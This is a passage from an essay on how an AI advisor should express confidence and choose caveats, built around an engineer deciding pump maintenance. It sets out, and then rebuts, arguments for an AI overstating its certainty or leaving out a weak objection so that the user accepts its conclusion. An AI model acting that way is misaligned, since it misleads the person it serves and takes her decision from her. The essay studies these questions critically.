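| Does it know what it asserts? | No | No | Yes, if the estimate is sound |
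| Does it have the support that its words signal? | No | No | Yes |

Overstatement is therefore at least misleading, even if it isn't always a lie. This doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Marsili retells the story of Saint Athanasius, whose pursuers failed to recognize him on the Nile and asked whether Athanasius was close. "He is not far from here," he replied, and they hurried on. Athanasius misled them without lying, and few people would blame him, because he had a good reason.

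### The case for exaggerating

In a 1989 magazine interview, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the temptation to exaggerate for a good reason. He said that scientists are bound to tell the whole truth, including every doubt, but that they also want to make the world better. In his view, that requires public support, which depends on news coverage, so scientists have to offer frightening scenarios and simple, dramatic statements, and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest.

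Critics have often quoted this passage as permission to exaggerate. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) reports that thousands of web pages carry a version that stops after the remark about balance. *Stephen Schneider and the “Double Ethical Bind” of Climate Change Communication* (Curry, 2011) includes Schneider's next sentence, "I hope that means being both." He later explained that scientists could do this by choosing metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and by backing short statements with longer documents.

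Schneider described a real conflict, but he didn't defend overstatement. The conflict arises largely because a television interview may leave time for only one or two sentences. The AI system has as much space as the engineer will read, and "80%" takes no longer to say than "certainly". The risk is instead that she may reject the conclusion once she hears the number.

The philosopher Stephen John makes an argument that fits this difficulty better. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), he uses the case of climate science to deny that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Most people can't assess the evidence for a scientific claim themselves. They accept it because they assume that scientific institutions hold claims to high standards. But many of them also have false ideas about how good science works. If scientists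 are open about an ordinary dispute, someone who thinks that competent scientists never disagree may wrongly conclude that their results are worthless.

*Lying increases trust in science* describes a similar effect. Transparency increases trust in science when the news is good but reduces it when the news is bad, because people idealize science as infallible. An institution that wanted only to be trusted would therefore do best to hide its bad news, by lying if necessary.

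If the engineer thinks a sound computer analysis always produces a definite answer, she may take "80%" as a sign that the system hasn't finished. The number would be accurate, but it would leave her with a false belief about the analysis.

A defender of overstatement can go further and argue that only the listener's final belief matters. In the earlier example, the engineer ends up 45% confident if the system reports its actual credence of 80%, and 55% confident if it says "certainly". The exaggeration leaves her 25 points below the system's credence instead of 35. If honesty means helping people see things as you see them, the exaggerated answer seems more honest.

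### Whose decision is it?

The argument from final beliefs is based on the mistaken assumption that the engineer's belief should be as close as possible to the system's. She may know things about the pumps that the system doesn't. If her doubts rest on independent experience, the two sets of evidence together support a probability of only about 31%, as the earlier calculation showed. The honest answer then leaves her belief at 45%, which is 14 points too high, and "certainly" leaves it 24 points too high. The system can't tell which answer would improve her belief unless it knows why she doubts the conclusion.

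Even if the system knew the right probability, the engineer would still have to decide whether it was high enough. Suppose one of the pumping stations supplies a hospital, and she won't change its maintenance unless she is at least 90% sure that the change is safe. A colleague responsible only for a fountain might accept 60%. These thresholds reflect what each stands to lose, and the engineer is responsible for the result. If the system just says "certainly", she can't judge whether the probability meets her threshold.

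Medicine once accepted this kind of substitution. Moore (2018), in a reply to John, recalls a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients about a cancer diagnosis. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, although they had no good evidence for this. Moore concludes that experts' distrust of the public matters at least as much as the public's distrust of experts. A patient who doesn't know her diagnosis can't decide how to spend her remaining time, even if her doctor means well. Similarly, the engineer can't plan for a one-in-five chance of failure that nobody has told her about.

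In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), the economist Charles Manski criticizes researchers who give exact predictions that their evidence can't support, and describes the damage this can do to policy. One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed laws for the US Congress. In March 2010, it predicted that health-care legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although nobody could have known the effects of such a complex law so exactly.

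Manski worries partly that certainty removes the reason to spread risks and to learn. If the engineer hears "80%", she might try the new schedule on a quarter of the pumps and compare them with the rest after two years. If the conclusion is false, she will have found that out without harming most of the pumps. If she hears "certainly", a trial will seem like a waste of time.

Some decision-makers ask for false precision. Manski repeats a story in which an economist offered President Lyndon Johnson a range for a forecast, and Johnson answered, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski considers several defences of certainty, including the claim that people can't cope with uncertainty, and concludes that certainty has some appeal in limited settings at most. In the pump case, an engineer's impatience doesn't justify exaggerating, because "80%" is already a single number.

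Overstatement also weakens the engineer's ability to catch the system's mistakes. The system plans to exaggerate only when it expects her to reject an honest answer, but those disagreements are her best chance to find an error. Suppose a fault in the data has led the system to assign 80% to a conclusion that deserves 30%. If it says "80%", she ends at 45% and rejects the conclusion, so the fault does no harm, but if it says "certainly", she accepts the conclusion.

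### How each side can reply

Defenders of overstatement can fairly point out that the engineer's freedom to reject conclusions can also do harm. Most conclusions that a well-calibrated system holds with 80% confidence are true, and each true one she rejects may mean a year of unnecessary breakdowns. An honest system will sometimes have to let her make an avoidable mistake. But this argument depends on the system being well calibrated on this kind of problem, and the calibration of Damani and colleagues' specially trained model was still off by 21 points on unfamiliar questions. Until someone has tested the system on similar maintenance decisions, the engineer also has to check its confidence in its own calibration.

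John's argument also has critics. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects the idea that experts may lie or conceal things to sustain public trust. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, argues that John's case looks weak once one considers journalists, who play an important part in how the public learns about science. Rather than recommend lying, *Lying increases trust in science* proposes teaching people that science is fallible, so that bad news no longer shocks them.

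This remedy is slow for an institution that addresses millions of people. John's argument is therefore strongest for public statements to an audience that can't ask questions. It is much weaker for an AI system talking to one engineer, because the system can explain to her that a sound analysis may produce a probability. If she understands this and still rejects the conclusion, her reason is no longer a false idea about computers.

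Opponents of overstatement sometimes claim too much as well. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) warns that trust begins to erode when people suspect that others are withholding information for their own good. That is plausible, but a well-hidden exaggeration may never arouse suspicion. The objections about risk and correction hold even then. The engineer who hears "certainly" loses the chance to apply her own threshold, whether or not she ever discovers the exaggeration.

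Emergencies are a harder case. Suppose a worker is standing beside a pump casing that the system is 80% sure is about to burst. The system has no time to discuss probabilities, but it can honestly shout "Get out!", because an instruction doesn't state a probability, and leaving the room would be sensible even at 10%. The system would need to overstate its certainty only if the worker refused to move unless told that the casing would certainly burst. Many people would then excuse the overstatement, as they excuse Athanasius, because a life is at stake. This excuse doesn't extend to a maintenance schedule that the engineer has weeks to consider.

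The engineer can also change what the system's words mean. If she tells it to answer "yes" whenever its credence is above 75%, a "yes" at 80% is accurate, and she knows how much uncertainty it may leave out. The same answer would mislead a board member who didn't know about that instruction.

### What developers require

Two leading developers have published rules on how their models should express confidence. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude says that Claude should be calibrated, acknowledge uncertainty where relevant, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Claude's confidence should follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with an official body's position.

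Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard of honesty than many people keep. The standard rules out white lies and false impressions created by technically true statements or selective framing, so it doesn't matter whether "certainly" is strictly a lie. It applies to Claude's sincere statements, so it doesn't prevent Claude from writing a one-sided essay when a user asks for one.

Anthropic wants Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and good arguments. It says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling people how it is influencing them. Overstatement in the pump case fails this test, because if the system added, "I said 'certainly' because I expected you to reject 80%", the engineer would go back to 80% and reject the conclusion.

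OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI asks them to communicate uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could have serious consequences. The engineer would accept the conclusion if the system said "certainly" and reject it if the system said "80%", so this rule requires the system to tell her that it is only 80% sure.

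OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Fein and colleagues proposed nearly the same order for reward models. Neither ranking alone determines when a model that is 80% sure should hedge, but OpenAI's rule about the user's behaviour gives some guidance.

The Model Spec also says that, by default, OpenAI's models should not mislead users, whether through false statements or by withholding information that would change the user's understanding. They should also never steer users to pursue an agenda of the model's own. In the pump example, the company has given the engineer the job of deciding how to reduce breakdowns. An AI system that manoeuvres her into a decision takes over that job, even if it is pursuing the company's goal and not its own agenda.

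These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, but the trained models may behave differently. For example, Liu and Cohan found in tests that different hedges from GPT-5 conveyed nearly the same confidence.

In an earlier paper, *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguished honesty (saying what one believes) from truthfulness (avoiding false statements). They favoured standards based on truthfulness, which outsiders could check, partly because it is hard to establish what an AI system believes. They proposed that systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this.

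Overstatement is hard to detect under this standard. If servicing the pumps less often does reduce breakdowns, an inspector will find no obvious falsehood in the statement that it "will certainly" do so. If it doesn't, she has to decide whether a 20% chance of error was unacceptable. To detect the exaggeration reliably, she would need to check many of the system's "certain" claims and count the false ones.

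### Should an AI meet a stricter standard than a person?

Evans and colleagues argued that AI systems should meet higher standards of truthfulness than people do. Human advisors often exaggerate, and society tolerates much of it. A tailor who says a suit looks "absolutely perfect" seldom does much harm. An AI system might deserve less tolerance because it talks to so many people.

Scale alone is a weaker reason against an AI exaggerating its certainty than it appears. A consultant who exaggerates ten conclusions a year, each at a credence of 80%, will back about two false ones. A model that does this once in each of a million conversations will back about 200,000 false conclusions, but also about 800,000 true ones. If each exaggeration did more good than harm, a million of them would do far more good than ten.

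A more important problem is that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the engineer gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, then hears "certainly" from an advisor who is four times as likely to use the word for a true claim as for a false one. She should move to 31% (see the earlier table). If two more independent, equally reliable advisors agree, she should reach about 88%. But if the three advisors are copies of one model with the same data, the second and third answers may add no information, in which case she should stay at 31%. Human consultants with different training and experience are more likely to disagree, which would alert her to a problem.

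Copies of a model also share a reputation. A consultant who is caught exaggerating loses his clients' trust, and his competitors may even benefit. But when users discover that one copy of a model exaggerates, they have reason to distrust every other copy, including those that hospitals and schools have been depending on for accurate answers.

The engineer's dependence on the system strengthens the case. She can examine every conclusion if it gives her three a month, but if it gives her three hundred, she has to choose which to examine, and its stated confidence may be her main guide. A system that inflates its confidence then influences which of its mistakes she looks for. The more of her work she hands over, the less able she is to notice this.

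None of these reasons applies only to AI. The head of a national health agency also speaks to millions of people who can't check what she says, and one exaggeration can damage trust in the whole agency. She should arguably meet the same strict standard. A small program that tells one gardener when to water tomatoes is less worrying. The standard should depend on how many people rely on an advisor and how easily they can check the advice, so it should be strict for widely used AI systems, whose many users can't easily check what they are told.

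AI systems are easier to hold to such a standard than people are. Before releasing a model, a developer can ask it ten thousand questions with known answers and compare its stated confidence with how often it is right. Nobody can test a human consultant so thoroughly. Evans and colleagues suggested that new institutions could evaluate AI systems before and after release, but warned that whoever controls the standard of truth could use it for censorship or propaganda. A calibration standard is somewhat safer from such abuse if it covers only questions with undisputed answers, but then it reveals less about the system's calibration on disputed ones, such as how often to service the pumps.

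A stricter standard could also put honest systems at a disadvantage. If a contractor guarantees that the old maintenance schedule is best, while the AI system gives its own proposal an 80% chance, the engineer may follow the contractor. Letting the system exaggerate in return would leave her with two unreliable advisors instead of one. It would also start the kind of contest Radzevick and Moore observed among human advisors, in which competition increased overconfidence.

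A strict standard would not justify excessive caution either. A developer that feared blame for confident mistakes might train its system to say "perhaps" about a claim it is 80% confident in. If the engineer took this to mean 50%, she would be off by 30 points, compared with 20 if she had heard "certainly" and taken it literally. She would also have less reason to try the change on even a few pumps.

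## Which caveats may an honest AI leave out?

An AI system can avoid overstating its confidence by giving its actual credence, but it still has to leave things out. Its "80%" might rest on forty small judgements about pumps, records and weather, and listing them all would make the few that matter hard to find, so an honest advisor has to choose what to mention. An advisor who wants the engineer to accept a conclusion can abuse that choice by leaving out whatever might make her doubt it, without stating a falsehood.

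### What silence conveys

In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners work out things that a speaker never says. They assume that the speaker is cooperating and so follows certain maxims. Two of these are to give as much information as the conversation needs and no more (the maxim of quantity) and to be relevant. In Grice's best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job, and mentions only that his English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. Readers infer that the student is bad at philosophy, because a cooperative professor would have mentioned anything good about his philosophy.

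Similarly, the chief engineer expects a cooperative advisor to mention any serious weakness in its analysis. If the system answers "80%" and stops, she will infer that there isn't one. If the data left out half of her pumps, she is wrong, and the system's silence misled her.

Mentioning too much can mislead her as well. She expects the system to mention only what is relevant, so she will take anything it mentions as worth her attention. If it lists a trivial objection next to a serious one, she may think that both deserve an afternoon's work.

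Language models often emphasize some aspects of a subject over others even when nobody asks them to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated everyday conversations with five models and found this framing in 34.3% of the replies. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also classified the replies, so the figure is approximate.

### Three standards for leaving something out

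The physicist Richard Feynman (1974), in *Cargo Cult Science*, asked scientists to report every detail that could cast doubt on a result, including other explanations they have ruled out and how they did so. He contrasted this with an advertisement claiming that Wesson Oil doesn't soak through food. The claim was true, but it wrongly implied that Wesson was better than its rivals, because at one temperature no oil soaks through food and at another they all do. Feynman didn't call the advertisement dishonest, but he thought scientists should meet a higher standard, including when they talk to the public.

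Feynman's standard suits a published experiment, which other scientists may study for weeks, better than it suits daily advice. If the system gives the engineer three hundred conclusions a month and lists twenty possible doubts about each, she would have six thousand doubts to read.

A narrower standard comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a takeover case. TSC's shareholders had voted to exchange their shares for shares and warrants in another company. (A warrant is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price.) The companies had told them that an investment bank considered the terms fair, partly because the offer was worth substantially more than the market price of their shares. The companies had not mentioned that the bank valued the warrants at about $3.50 each, below their market price of $5.25. An appeals court calculated that the bank's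 lower value would cut the apparent gain on TSC's common shares from 22% to 2%.

The appeals court had ruled that companies must disclose any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court rejected this rule because it could lead managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It held that companies must disclose a fact only if it is material, meaning there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would give it real weight when voting. It left the question of whether the companies had misled shareholders about the gain for trial.

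Under a third standard, the decision test, an advisor must mention a fact if it would change this particular listener's belief or choice. The Supreme Court quoted a similar rule from an earlier case, about whether shareholders might have voted differently if they had known an omitted fact. The Court did not require proof that they would have, since nobody can be certain how they would have voted. It added that disclosure rules exist to give shareholders an informed choice as well as a fair deal, which suggests that a good outcome doesn't excuse a material omission.

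The materiality test and the decision test can require different caveats when a listener is unusual. A reasonable engineer might not care whether the analysis covered pumps that run at night, so the materiality test could allow the system to leave this out. But the decision test requires the system to mention it to an engineer whose night pumps supply a hospital.

### Three caveats about the pumps

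Suppose the system is ready to tell the engineer that servicing the pumps less often has an 80% chance of reducing breakdowns. It could add any of these caveats:

- a routine disclaimer: "AI systems can make mistakes."
- an untested assumption: "The data cover only pumps less than ten years old. I have assumed that older pumps respond in the same way." Half of the company's pumps are thirty years old.
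- a weak objection: "A neighbouring company serviced three pumps less often, and one of them broke down within a month." The system has taken this into account, and it lowered its credence from 81% to 80%. But the engineer knows the neighbouring company well and would probably give the story far more weight.

| Caveat | Feynman's standard | Materiality test | Decision test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine disclaimer | May omit, since it gives no detail about this result | May omit, since a reasonable engineer knows it already | May omit, unless she has forgotten it |
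| Untested assumption | Must mention | Must mention | Must mention |
| Weak objection | Must mention, with the reason for discounting it | Can probably omit | Must mention, because it would change her choice |

### Do readers notice routine disclaimers?

A disclaimer that appears on every answer can't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Disclaimers that appear on only some answers may not show which ones are risky either. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* examined answers about ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation between how often the answers to a case carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

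People also tend to pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. *Safety Nudges* (2026) cites research that found this with computer security warnings, but calls for longer trials to learn whether it also happens with warnings about AI.

Most people already know that AI can make mistakes, as routine disclaimers warn. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of these, 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does. When respondents marked phrases as helpful or unhelpful, they responded poorly to general statements that AI makes mistakes and better to advice to check the results. Some also wanted to know how to check. These answers show what people like, which may differ from what they notice or act on. Kelley and colleagues suggest that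 new users may need general reminders more often than experienced ones.

There is little experimental evidence. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short texts that had a disclaimer in small print, in bold or in a banner, or no disclaimer at all. How the disclaimer was displayed made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. But they rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.1 out of 5 even when there was none, so we can learn little from these ratings. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more.

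More specific warnings can fail too. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which writers reviewed paragraphs that an AI had written to express their views. Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1% of the paragraphs. Warnings, such as one that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, did not reliably change this rate. The writers may have accepted some distortion in return for clearer prose.

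### Fewer medical disclaimers, but plenty of referrals

AI systems have already dropped many of their routine medical disclaimers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted the answers with disclaimers such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". These appeared in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, and in an average of 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

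The same researchers report that the share of answers about medical images with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images, which would put the average for the four 2025 models at about 10%.

Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers to be compulsory in medical answers, but earlier disclaimers were not concentrated where mistakes are most dangerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 80.7% of its answers about mental health and only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions.

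The count also excluded advice to see a doctor, which is often more useful than a reminder that the model isn't one. A patient with chest pain can act on "go to the emergency department now", but "I am an AI" doesn't help them decide what to do. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues included such advice in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026). In July 2025, they gave four models 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the patient should consult a professional, and all four models gave stronger advice when the case was more urgent.

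Other counts vary widely. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays, while Sharma and colleagues found none in the November 2024 version's answers about mammograms. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, newer models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were asked about back pain. They included disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images. The rates depend on the questions as well as the models, so they don't show that AI systems have stopped giving medical warnings.

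### An assumption nobody has tested

One could defend leaving out the assumption about older pumps because the system's "80%" already allows for the risk that it is false. Suppose the system assigns the assumption an 85% chance of being true, and the conclusion is 92% likely if it is true and 12% likely if it is false. The overall probability is then 0.85 × 0.92 + 0.15 × 0.12, or 80%, so the stated probability is accurate with or without the caveat.

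However, the engineer learns from the caveat where most of the risk lies. She may already know that older pumps wear differently, in which case the conclusion is only 12% likely to be true. If she doesn't know, she may be able to find out from her records.

If she accepted 100 conclusions like this one at 80%, about 80 would be true and 20 false. If she could first check each assumption and accepted only the conclusions whose assumptions held, she would accept about 85, of which about 78 would be true and 7 false. She would also miss about 2 true conclusions. She can't make this improvement if the advisor leaves out the assumptions, however well calibrated its probabilities are.

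But pointing out one weakness may distract people from others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing which parts of an AI system's answer were uncertain. One of them led people to click fewer links, do fewer web searches and report relying more on the system. The engineer might similarly check only the older pumps, so the system should not imply that nothing else is worth checking.

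### A weak objection the engineer would overrate

The neighbouring company's story is the hard case. Suppose the engineer now trusts the system enough to give its advice a weight of 0.6. When she hears "80%", she moves from 10% to 52% and accepts the conclusion. If she also hears the story, she halves the odds, ends at about 35% and rejects the conclusion.

A good argument for leaving the story out is that the system has already lowered the probability by the one point the story warrants. If the engineer lowers her estimate again when she hears the story, she counts the same evidence twice. Mentioning the story would also imply that it matters. Every advisor leaves out many weak objections, and nobody calls a doctor dishonest for not mentioning that a patient's cousin disliked the treatment.

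But the doctor leaves out the cousin's opinion because it is unimportant, whereas the system would leave out the story because it might change the engineer's mind. The system is steering her if it would leave out this story of failure but include an equally weak one about a neighbour whose pumps did well.

The effects of this kind of selection add up. Suppose there are ten weak but true points, five for the conclusion and five against, and each should raise or lower the odds by a factor of 1.2. Together they cancel out. If the system mentions only the five in favour, an engineer who starts at 50% and weighs each one correctly will end at 71%.

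The system may also be wrong about how weak the objection is. The engineer may know that the neighbour's pumps are the same model as hers and draw from the same river. She could then seem to overrate the objection only because she knows something the system doesn't.

Two securities cases suggest limits on what the system may leave out. In the TSC case, the companies disputed whether the buyer controlled TSC. The Supreme Court noted that they still had to disclose the buyer's 34% stake and its five nominees on TSC's board, because these facts obviously suggested control. So a company can't hide such facts just because it believes they point to a false conclusion. In 2011, a drug manufacturer argued that it had to disclose reports of side effects only if they were statistically significant. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test For Federal Securities Law Claims* (2011)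 explains that the Court rejected that argument. By the same reasoning, the system can't dismiss the story just because three pumps are too few for a statistical test.

Leaving out the story also takes the decision away from the engineer. Feynman described an astronomer friend who was going to talk about his work on the radio and feared losing public support if he admitted it had no practical applications. Feynman thought his friend should say so anyway, and that if people then refused to support the work, "that's their decision".

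An AI advisor can leave out weak points to save time, as long as it applies the same cut-off to both sides. But it shouldn't drop a point because it expects that point to decide the user's choice, because that would be making the choice for the user. If that point is a story, the advisor can mention it and explain why the story counts for little.

### Mentioning an objection and answering it

Research on persuasion suggests that mentioning caveats reduces an AI advisor's persuasiveness less than might be expected. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, describes his 1999 review of experiments comparing one-sided messages, which give only supporting arguments, with two-sided messages, which also mention opposing ones. Two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages when they answered the objections they raised (average correlation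 0.08 across 42 studies) and less persuasive when they did not (average correlation −0.05 across 65 studies).

Both effects are small. If one person heard a message that answered objections and another heard a one-sided message, the first would be more persuaded about 54% of the time. If the message mentioned the objections without answering them, the figure would be about 47%. These averages cover many topics and audiences, so they don't predict how one engineer will react. But they suggest that a bare list of objections is a poor way to be candid, because readers must guess how much each one matters.

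People who already disagree may respond better to a two-sided message. *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2024) found in three studies with 963 participants that such messages can make people with strong attitudes more open to the opposite view. The engineer, who starts out 90% sure that the conclusion is false, may be one of these people, but could become more open to the conclusion without accepting it.

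An advisor can't earn this openness by admitting only trivial objections. The British Psychological Society's *People on opposite sides* describes a related study in which some two-sided messages included only weak opposing arguments, such as that guns are bad because they make upsetting loud noises. These messages worked no better than one-sided ones. If the system mentions the neighbour's three pumps but not its assumption about the older ones, the engineer may reasonably suspect that it chose the objection that was easier to answer.

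The system could tell her, "A neighbouring company had a breakdown soon after trying this, but with only three pumps that could easily be bad luck, and my 80% already accounts for it." She may still give the story too much weight and reject a true conclusion. But she can ask the neighbour why the pump failed, and reconsider if the cause was a faulty seal unrelated to servicing.

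## How can an honest AI be believed without overstating?

The AI system can't honestly answer "certainly", but it can choose how to present its 80% estimate, and the chief engineer can learn to interpret its answers. Some ways of doing this make true conclusions easier to accept without making false ones equally persuasive.

### Two kinds of confidence

In *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (Greenberg, 2021), a podcast interview, the writer Julia Galef distinguishes epistemic confidence, which is how certain someone is of a claim, from social confidence, which is how self-assured someone seems. Saying you are 99.99% sure who will win an election shows epistemic confidence, while speaking in a steady voice and taking charge of a meeting shows social confidence. Galef argues that people need social confidence to win followers, and that epistemic confidence hardly matters for this.

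Galef's main example is Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. He thought that about 10% of internet start-ups succeeded, and raised this to 30% for Amazon because he rated his idea and abilities highly. He then told early investors that Amazon had about a 70% chance of failing. Some invested anyway, and those whose accounts she found talked about his passion, energy and preparation.

Galef's evidence comes from the people who invested. Bezos persuaded about 20 people to invest roughly $50,000 each, while 40 turned him down (Smith, 2025, *I had to take 60 meetings*). He later called his warning "a little naive", although he still thought it was true and suspected that the real odds had been worse. Nobody knows how many of the 40 would have invested without the warning. Many had never heard of the internet, which was reason enough to refuse. The story shows that a candid advisor can succeed, but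 it doesn't rule out that candour puts some people off.

Investors also needed less certainty than the chief engineer does. A $50,000 investment with a 30% chance of success breaks even on average if success returns about $167,000, and a successful start-up can return far more. But the engineer rejects any conclusion she thinks is less than 50% likely to be true.

In an article for NBC Bay Area, Galef describes two studies of how people judge confidence. In one, from 2012, researchers filmed students working in small groups and asked other people to rate how capable each student seemed. The ratings depended mostly on how much the students talked and how relaxed they looked, and hardly at all on how sure they said they were. In the other, actors displayed different combinations of confident manner and stated certainty, with similar results. These studies measured impressions of people, not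 whether anyone accepted a particular claim, but they fit Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people rated advisors lower for saying "I am not sure" but not for giving a probability.

Greenberg advises people who want to sound more confident to find the closest statement they fully believe and say that firmly. For example, a founder who can't honestly say "we're going to be the best in the world" can say "our goal is to be the best in the world". But Greenberg adds that listeners barely notice the difference, which is a problem as well as an advantage. If the engineer hears a goal as a promise, the system has misled her even though the sentence was true, so the firm statement has to be true as she will understand it.

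### Speaking plainly about AI danger

Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns advanced AI could kill everyone. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urges people who share this fear to say so without apology. He argues that listeners will treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it.

Soares explains in a footnote that by "cowardice" he means the content of what people say, not their tone. He describes a dinner at which he encouraged other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. Their boldest remarks were about dangers such as AI helping Iran to build nuclear material. The official replied that a superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity, and that this could start within three years. The guests had replaced their real worry with one that was easier to say. The AI system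 would do the same if it believed its conclusion about the pumps but only suggested that the company "review its maintenance schedule".

Soares doesn't ask anyone to state a higher probability than they hold. In the comments on a copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he says that nobody should pretend to find something obvious. He complains that people who disagree about whether the risk is 25% or 90% often sound unsure about everything, even though they agree that the race to build superintelligence is reckless. He wants them to start with that agreement.

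That is honest only if the shared judgement holds at both probabilities. One commenter who puts the risk nearer 25% replied that he couldn't simply call for a stop, because a badly managed one might make things worse. In the pump example, the system could firmly recommend a small trial whether it thought the conclusion 30% or 80% likely, but changing the schedule for every pump might be sensible only at 80%.

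Another critic objected to presenting contested claims as obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and may find it harder to ask for reasons. Most engineers would find the system's conclusion odd, so the system should admit this instead of presenting it as common sense. Soares himself suggests politely saying "my best understanding of the evidence is" and then offering to discuss the reasons.

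Soares also thinks that a weak proposal can undermine a strong claim. He had advised the people drafting SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, to be much more explicit about extinction. He thinks politicians took the bill for ordinary industry regulation, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than reports. A friend who helped write it thought that a milder bill might have passed. Soares admits that the bill's failure fits both explanations. But his point about consistency seems right for the AI system too. If it says "80%" and then recommends only further study, the engineer may conclude that it doesn't believe its own number.

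There is little evidence that bluntness works. Soares and his co-author asked roughly seven national security professionals to comment on their forthcoming book about the danger of AI, and five praised it strongly. Most of the elected officials and AI workers they approached declined to comment. The praise shows that some important people will listen to a blunt claim, but we can't tell whether they would have ignored a cautious one, because nobody tested a milder version of the book.

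### The pump case, rewritten

The system could tell the chief engineer:

> "I recommend servicing the pumps less often, although this goes against normal practice. There is an 80% chance that it will reduce breakdowns. The main reason is that the pumps in my data broke down most often in the weeks just after a service. The main doubt is that all those pumps were less than ten years old, and half of yours are thirty. You can check your repair records to see whether your older pumps also fail most often just after a service. If they do, the chance rises to about 92%. If they don't, it falls to about 12%, and I would withdraw the recommendation."

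The recommendation is firm, and the probability is the one the system actually assigns. The last two figures come from the earlier example, in which the system gave an 85% chance that older pumps respond like newer ones. They apply only if the repair records settle the question. If the records were patchy, the estimate should change less.

Checking the records helps the engineer more than a confident tone would. With the earlier starting belief of 10% and weight of 0.5, an answer of "80%" raises her belief only to 45%. If she checks the records and they support the assumption, the system's figure rises to 92% and her belief to 51%, just enough to accept the conclusion. She also has reason to give the advice more weight by then, because she has seen some of the evidence herself. If the records contradict the assumption, her belief ends at 11% and she rejects a conclusion that is probably false.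 "Certainly" would have raised her belief to 55% whether or not the records supported the assumption.

Without the check, the statement could persuade her just because it is long. It has a little over a hundred words, about as many as the long explanations that made people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment more confident in answers, whether right or wrong.

### Learning what "likely" means

The engineer can also correct for how the system hedges by logging each claim with the hedge it used and later recording whether the claim was true. If 22 of the 25 claims it called "likely" were true, she can read its next "likely" as about 88%. This works even if the system hedges too much or too little, as long as it does so consistently.

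A short record can mislead her, so she should combine it with a starting guess. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard formula for this:

estimate = (S × starting guess + number true) ÷ (S + number true + number false)

S is the number of results that the starting guess counts as. In the table, S is 10, and the starting guesses are the CIA's meanings of "almost certainly" (90%) and "likely" (75%), plus a guess of 50% for "possibly". The fifth column gives a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of long-run rates that fit the record.

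| Phrase | Starting guess | Proved true | Record | Rates that fit the record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certainly" | 90% | 48 of 50 | 96% | 87% to 99% | 95% |
| "Likely" | 75% | 22 of 25 | 88% | 70% to 96% | 84% |
| "Possibly" | 50% | 3 of 5 | 60% | 23% to 88% | 53% |

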